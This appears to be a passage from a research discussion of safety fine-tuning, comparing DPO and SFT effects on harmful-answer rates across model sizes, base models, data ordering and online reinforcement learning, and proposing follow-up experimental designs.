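Model size could change the outcome. Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their method's rate of harmful answers was lower than standard DPO's by 1.6 points in the smallest model, 13 in the middle one and 29 in the largest, mainly because standard DPO worked less well as the models grew. They used one seed and the same training setup at all three sizes. Given Mahadik and Golebiowski's finding about learning rates, part of the trend may be due to tuning. Running the crossed design at several sizes would require tuning the training setup separately for each size.

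The choice of base model may matter even more. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), a Llama model and a 3B Qwen model both scored 92.8 on harmful prompts after SFT. DPO then raised Llama's score to about 96 and lowered Qwen's to about 86. Their scores on harmless prompts moved in the same directions, as if DPO had made Llama more likely to refuse in general and Qwen less likely. An interaction found in one family of models might not appear in another, so the three central models need to be trained again from at least one other base model.

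In that study, the order of the pairs (harmless first, harmful first or mixed) changed the scores by less than a point. Kumar and colleagues found a larger effect from sorting by difficulty, which cut the share of AdvBench prompts that their Llama model answered harmfully from 15.6% to 8.5%.

The order of the stages may also affect the comparison. DPO usually follows SFT, so researchers measure its effects soon after training, when later training may already have weakened the effects of SFT. Adding a round of SFT on harmless data after every run would show which kind of suppression lasts.

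Online reinforcement learning poses a more basic problem. The loss and the data can't vary independently, because the model generates its own training text. A loss that makes obscenities rarer also removes them from the data, and soon there are none left to penalize.

Researchers could still save every answer that the online model samples, along with its reward, and train a second model on the saved answers with SFT or DPO. Both models would train on the same text in the same order. But another model would have generated the second model's training text, and the generated-answer control of Fraser and colleagues suggests that a model changes less when it trains on answers it generated itself. The experiment would therefore have to treat the source of the answers as a third factor, along with their content and the loss function.
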